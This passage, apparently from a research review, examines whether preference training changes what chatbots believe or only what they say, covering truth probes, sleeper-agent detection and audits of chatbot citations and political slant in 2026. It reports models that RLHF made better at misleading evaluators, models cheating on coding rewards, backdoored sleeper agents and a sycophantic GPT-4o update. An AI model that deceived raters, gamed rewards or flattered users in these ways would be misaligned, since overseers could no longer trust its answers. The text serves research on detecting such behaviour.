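If a model's internal activity still reflects the truth when its answers are wrong, a developer could use a probe to catch convincing mistakes that raters miss. Wen and colleagues tried this on a model that RLHF had made better at misleading evaluators.

They started from a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues had developed at Anthropic to detect *sleeper agents*, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The method takes the difference between a model's activity when it answers "no" and when it answers "yes" to whether it is a helpful AI. Given a random flawed program from one sleeper agent and a random sound program, the method could identify the flawed one 99.3% of the time.

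Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small trainable classifier. They tried various settings and layers and reported the best result. The classifier still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

There are at least two possible explanations. One is that the model didn't represent its wrong answers as wrong, so a probe had no such knowledge to find. RLHF barely changed how often the model was correct, and a 7-billion-parameter model will get many hard problems wrong because it can't solve them. The sleeper agent, by contrast, had been trained to write flawed programs on cue, which probably left a distinctive internal signal.

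Alternatively, the model may have represented some of its errors, but the probe was unsuited to detecting them. The probe's training examples were about whether the model was helpful, so it wasn't a truth direction like the one Du and colleagues used. Work by Taufeeque and colleagues, which *Honesty Is a Race* also cites, makes this explanation more plausible. They studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks with checkable rewards. Probes fitted to that kind of task distinguished cheating code from honest code much better than general deception probes did.

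Wen and colleagues' result shows that a probe can be nearly perfect on deliberately planted misbehaviour and useless on the errors that ordinary training produces. It doesn't show that RLHF erased the model's knowledge of the truth. Before using a truth probe on answers about supplements, a developer would have to test it on mistakes about supplements, and even then it could only catch errors that the model represents as errors.

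### Telling a changed belief from a changed habit

Most of these results suggest that training changes what models say more than what they represent. Hillel and colleagues' result suggests the opposite. They used preference tuning to instill a false claim in a model, which then chose the falsehood in almost every multiple-choice trial. *Machine Bullshit* measures belief with much the same kind of question. By that standard, Hillel and colleagues' model had come to believe the claim, whereas the shopping assistant had mostly changed what it said.

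But a multiple-choice answer can also be a habit. The model may have learned to pick certain words whenever a certain subject comes up, while its internal activity still marks the claim as false. The two explanations predict different results, so researchers could test them by combining several of the methods above. They would choose a version of the sleep supplement claim that good trials have refuted and the original model rejects, then use preference tuning to teach the model that the supplement works.

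| Test after training | If only the habit changed | If the belief changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the claim in another language or role | The model often gives the true answer | The model usually repeats the falsehood |
| Apply a truth probe fitted before training | The claim stays on the false side | The claim moves to the true side |
| Ask questions that depend on the claim but don't mention it | Answers fit the trials | Answers fit the falsehood |
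| Train the model to be frank about unrelated subjects | The true answer returns | The falsehood remains until the model sees evidence against it |

The last test may be the most revealing because training a model to be frank about cars or history gives it no information about supplements. Such training could restore the true answer only if the model still represented that answer. Results could also fall between the two columns, because training may both weaken a belief and change a habit.

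The experiment would need a second copy of the model, trained on neutral preference pairs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* includes a similar control for its own training against sycophancy. If the probe's readings also shifted in the control copy, the shift would be a side effect of further training. Researchers should also check that the old probe still works on other medical claims after training, including misconceptions. Otherwise, they could mistake a rotation of the truth direction for a change in belief.

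A similar design could measure whether a model has come to trust a source. Researchers could attribute the same claim to the health agency and then to the wellness site, and compare the probe's readings before and after the model is trained on raters' choices. The probe would have to read the model's activity on the claim itself, because the sentence "The agency says the supplement works" is true whenever the agency has said so, even if the supplement does nothing. If training made the agency's name shift the probe's readings further towards "true", the raters would have changed how much the model relies on the agency as evidence. If the model only cited the agency more often, they might have changed only its choice of links.

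## What tests of deployed chatbots show about the sources they trust

Outsiders can rarely use probes on commercial chatbots, because most developers keep their models' internal activity private. They can instead ask a chatbot which sources are reliable, show it the same story under different outlets' names, or count the sites it links to. These tests often give conflicting results, partly because the links in a chatbot's answers depend on more than how it rates each outlet.

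### Asking models to rate news outlets

Yang and Menczer, whose work Khan and colleagues describe, asked language models to rate the credibility of news sources. The models rated each source without an article or a question to answer. A model could give the wellness site a low rating and still repeat the site's claim about the sleep supplement.

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 English-language news sites. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers had started with 7,715 sites, half of which NewsGuard rates as reliable, and kept those that were still active and had enough text. They asked each model to rate each outlet as reliable or unreliable, describe its politics and give keywords to explain the verdict. They did not define reliability, so the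 models had to apply their own standards.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. They agreed with it less often on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of those unreliable. Loru and colleagues also compared the models' classifications of 977 of the sites with ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a similar service that uses three levels of credibility. The models classified more than 90% of the high-credibility sites as reliable and more than 90% of the low-credibility ones as unreliable. But GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable, and Llama 66%. Some of the disagreement with NewsGuard may therefore come from the models using a stricter cut-off.

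The errors varied with political leaning, which a strict cut-off alone should not cause. To compare groups fairly, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of political leaning and reliability. Among sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, all three models rated right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

This is evidence of a political slant only if NewsGuard's own ratings are fair, which is open to dispute. NewsGuard also considers things a homepage may not reveal, such as whether an outlet corrects its mistakes, so the models may have relied on tone and subject matter. The homepage keywords they listed as decisive fit that explanation. Those for unreliable sites included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while GPT-4o mini and Llama often listed "local news" for reliable sites. The keywords a model lists may not be what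 determined its verdict, but if these were, a political group could look more reliable by designing its website like a local newspaper's.

### The same story under different names

Khan and colleagues put different outlets' names on equivalent stories to remove differences in content, and they ran similar tests with research journals and online shops. In each area, they compared the ranking implied by a model's choices with the ranking it gave when asked directly.

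How closely the two rankings agreed varied widely between models, and preferences tended to appear stronger when the researchers asked the models directly. A credibility score like those Yang and Menczer collected may therefore poorly predict how a chatbot treats an outlet's articles. Khan and colleagues conclude that auditors need to test a model under conditions close to actual use.

Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same sources. The researchers suggest that these models agree because they learned from much of the same web text. Agreement between models from different companies makes it less likely that one company's raters caused the preferences, but raters at several companies could still have caused them if, for example, they shared the same view of *The New York Times*.

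Some of the preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name, but in only 53% when it was identified by its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck. If a model judges a source by how its name looks, an impostor with a similar name might benefit from the real outlet's reputation.

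The researchers then used real articles from AllSides, a news aggregator that presents coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. For each of 3,855 news events, a model received one article of each kind and had to choose one. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some runs and showed them in others. They also swapped names, for example by putting left-leaning outlets' names on right-leaning articles and vice versa.

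Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose articles largely by outlet name. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The models were already less likely to choose right-leaning articles when the names were hidden, so the names increased an existing skew. Looking only at the final choices would therefore overestimate how much of the skew came from the content.

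Telling the models not to favour any news source made little difference and in some cases increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist sources. Instructions worked better when they gave a model something to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Telling a chatbot to look for large controlled trials might therefore do more to help it judge health claims on their merits than telling it to ignore the publisher's name, although this experiment did not test that.

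Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the models' preferences are desirable. When two stories are equally well written, it is reasonable to choose the one from the outlet that makes fewer mistakes. To find out whether the models prefer the more accurate outlets, researchers would have to compare the preferences with each outlet's record of factual errors.

### Two models built from the same base

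Khan and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had markedly different source preferences, even though both come from the same base model. Since the two models began with the same knowledge of news outlets, journals and shops, the difference must have arisen in later training.

It did not necessarily come from raters. Meta's post-training of the Instruct version included preference training, while DeepSeek trained its version on text written by R1, a larger DeepSeek reasoning model. DeepSeek's version could have picked up R1's preferences by imitation, and those preferences may come from R1's base model or any stage of its training. The two companies' methods also differed in too many other ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

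The DPO experiment by Song and colleagues gives more direct evidence that training can create a source preference. Together, the two studies make it plausible that raters influence which outlets a chatbot trusts, but they don't show how much of any commercial chatbot's behaviour is due to that influence.

Khan and colleagues also looked for an explanation for the rankings in the text that base models learn from. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared with the phrase more often. The counts therefore don't explain the rankings. What the text says about each outlet might, but the researchers did not measure that.

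### The links in election answers

Khan and colleagues gave their models the articles to choose from. Many deployed chatbots search the web for their own material, so an unreliable site can get into an answer because it was easy to find. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, several organisations checked which sites chatbots cited.

NewsGuard asked seven chatbots questions related to 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six on each side of politics. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports percentages for the chatbots' 168 answers, which imply the following counts.

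| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Altogether, 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer told the user that a site was partisan. The lack of warnings is a more robust finding than the ranking of the chatbots, because Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers.

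According to 聯合新聞網's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, a Taiwanese news report on the audit, NewsGuard based its questions on the 12 sites' recent coverage. This made the sites more likely to appear in the search results than they would be for a typical question, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

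Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. Even a search tool with no political preference would probably have found more of their articles.

NPR found similar citations outside NewsGuard's sample. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional race cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site that had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. Huo, who reported the story, found that Google's products avoided promoting such sites. That difference could come from Google's search ranking rather than from how Google and OpenAI trained their models.

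One man created another site, the Ballot Brief, to influence chatbots' answers about the election. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. In NewsGuard's audit, ChatGPT had cited partisan sites more often than Copilot, so neither chatbot was consistently better at avoiding them.

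In the newspaper's first round of tests, Claude relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but in the second it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. New search results could have caused this even if the model's assessment of the site had stayed the same. An auditor who ran only one round could have misjudged which sources Claude favours.

Rater feedback may still contribute to the problem. In Search Arena's votes, answers with more citations won more often, even when the citations were irrelevant. Training a chatbot on votes like these would do little to stop it from citing a doubtful local news site.

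### What counts as a failed answer

In May 2026, Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, published an audit in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

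Forum AI's summary, quoted in TechRadar's *Según un nuevo estudio, los chatbots con IA se equivocaron*, explains that Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if it contained a wrong fact, had a clear partisan slant or cited foreign state-controlled media. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so roughly 54% failed only because of their slant or sources. It would therefore be misleading to use the 90% figure to say that chatbots get 90% of election questions wrong.

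The source test is also strict. Citing the Russian state broadcaster RT might be a mistake in an answer about the war in Ukraine, but it might be a good way to document the Russian government's position. In answers about foreign policy, the four chatbots cited state-controlled media 35% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 51%. Yet ChatGPT scored highest for factual accuracy, with 91.1% compared with 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The accuracy scores may cover a different set of questions, but they suggest that a chatbot can cite sources an auditor distrusts and still get most facts right.

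NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported more favourable results using a different definition. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russian forces had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected that premise, and on average the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

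A chatbot could cite a state outlet and still pass NPR's test if it challenged the false story, but Forum AI would have marked the same answer as a failure. NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which is necessary to tell whether chatbots leave people worse informed than the alternative. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the engines.

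Chatbots may recognise a well-known propaganda story more easily than a small mistake in a question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news, in six regions and languages. Many answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their performance fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. They also did worse in Hindi than in the other languages.

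The graders also differed. Forum AI used its own AI model, built with help from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. NPR analysed the answers itself, using NewsGuard's fact-checks. Independent experts could measure how often Forum AI's grader is wrong by grading a random sample of the answers in its audit.

Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. This resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that a model's wrong answers became harder to spot after RLHF. A simpler possibility is that professional-looking answers are longer and make more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. Comparing the number of errors per claim would help distinguish the two explanations.

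An omission can also count as bias. Fox News reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude largely ignored a controversy about a Democratic Senate candidate when asked about the latest developments involving him. Fox News had an interest in the complaint because the controversy came from its own reporting. Its article quoted the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group, which says that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. One question about one candidate is not enough to establish that claim. To measure omissions fairly, an auditor would have to decide in advance which stories a good answer should mention and apply the same rule to candidates of both parties.

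### Political answers and the companies' replies

*The Washington Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* tested the slant of chatbots' opinions rather than their links. Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen policy questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The percentages in the table come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

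| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but they were balanced in different ways. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer. Grok took a single side in 73% of its answers, so a user who asked it one question would probably hear only one side, but its answers as a whole were divided fairly evenly between left and right.

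The results seem consistent. Schaul asked each model each question five times and had another AI model classify the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the proportions of left- and right-leaning arguments remained fairly stable. But the classifier was an OpenAI model, and the newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI. Human graders from both parties would have been a better check on the reporter's judgement of what counts as left or right.

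The test does not measure accuracy. Many of the questions are about values, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. On others, a balanced answer could mislead because, as The Decoder points out, some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources.

Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the newspaper's findings about their models. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room to provide context. The length limit may well have pushed some models to choose a side, although Gemini included both sides in 30 words. The newspaper also accessed the models through the developer interface and supplied its own instructions, so the same model could answer differently in the consumer app, where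 the company's instructions apply.

OpenAI told the newspaper it works to measure and reduce political bias, and Anthropic said it tests extensively for bias before every launch. Such tests could help settle the disagreement if the companies ran them on the versions that outsiders tested and published the questions, system instructions, answers and grading rules. Auditors should be equally open. *The Washington Post* published its code, and Anthropic asked to see the data behind Forum AI's audit.

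The questions came from an earlier study that complicates the idea that raters cause the slant. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed answers from older models to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, said that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position. If a company's raters shared this preference, training on their ratings should reward balance, and GPT-5.5's one-sided answers would need another explanation, such as a lean in the base model that later training failed to remove. However, OpenAI's raters may differ from the general public, and the study used longer answers than the newspaper did.

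### Separating raters from other causes

If a chatbot answers the supplement question and links to the wellness site, the user can't tell from the link alone why the chatbot chose it. Raters may have rewarded similar links in training. But the base model may also have been trained on thousands of pages that praise the site, the search tool may have ranked the site first, the developer may have a contract with the site's owner, or the chatbot may have hidden instructions to prefer consumer websites.

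Search probably explains much of what the election audits found. TechRadar reports that failures to retrieve good information caused more than 70% of the errors that Forum AI observed. After NewsGuard's audit, Microsoft said that Copilot bases its answers on high-quality search results. If a search tool returns only partisan sites, even a model trained on excellent ratings cannot cite a better source, though it can reject those sites and say that it found no reliable source.

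Commercial and legal arrangements also affect which sites a chatbot can use. The Stanford HAI summary says that legal considerations and how search and summarising were engineered both shaped chatbots' citations. According to Fox News, *The Atlantic* signed a deal in 2024 that gave OpenAI access to its archives for training. If ChatGPT often cites the magazine, the reason may be that raters admire its journalism or that its articles are easier for the system to obtain.

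System instructions are hard to detect from outside. The Decoder notes that Grok often gave left-leaning answers but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched the public views of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder suspects that someone intervened deliberately. If so, they could have added a line to Grok's instructions, a rule for its raters or more training examples, and outsiders cannot tell which from the answers alone.

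OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case in which a developer linked user feedback to a change in a deployed chatbot. The company could investigate because it knew what had changed since the previous version. Users could see that ChatGPT had become more flattering, but they could not trace this to the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of those data either. The case concerned agreement with users, so it provides no direct evidence about which sources chatbots trust.

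Developers could let outsiders run similar investigations. The most useful disclosure would be a record of every page the search tool returned, including those the chatbot did not cite. Auditors could then tell whether ChatGPT chose the *Kalamazoo Beacon* over an established newspaper or whether the search returned no better source.

Auditors would also need access to the model as it was just before preference training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search tool returns a partisan site for 80 of 100 election questions and the finished chatbot cites that site in 50 answers. Auditors could give the earlier model the same search results and system instructions. If it cited the site 48 times, preference training would have made little difference, but if it cited the site only 20 times, preference training would probably have caused much of the problem.

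To find out whether raters had favoured the site, auditors would need a summary of the preference data that shows how often raters chose an answer citing the site over one that did not, and what the developer had told them about sources. If raters preferred answers citing the site only when those answers contained more links, they were probably rewarding the number of citations. If they also preferred them to answers with equally many links and similar content, the site's name itself probably appealed to them.
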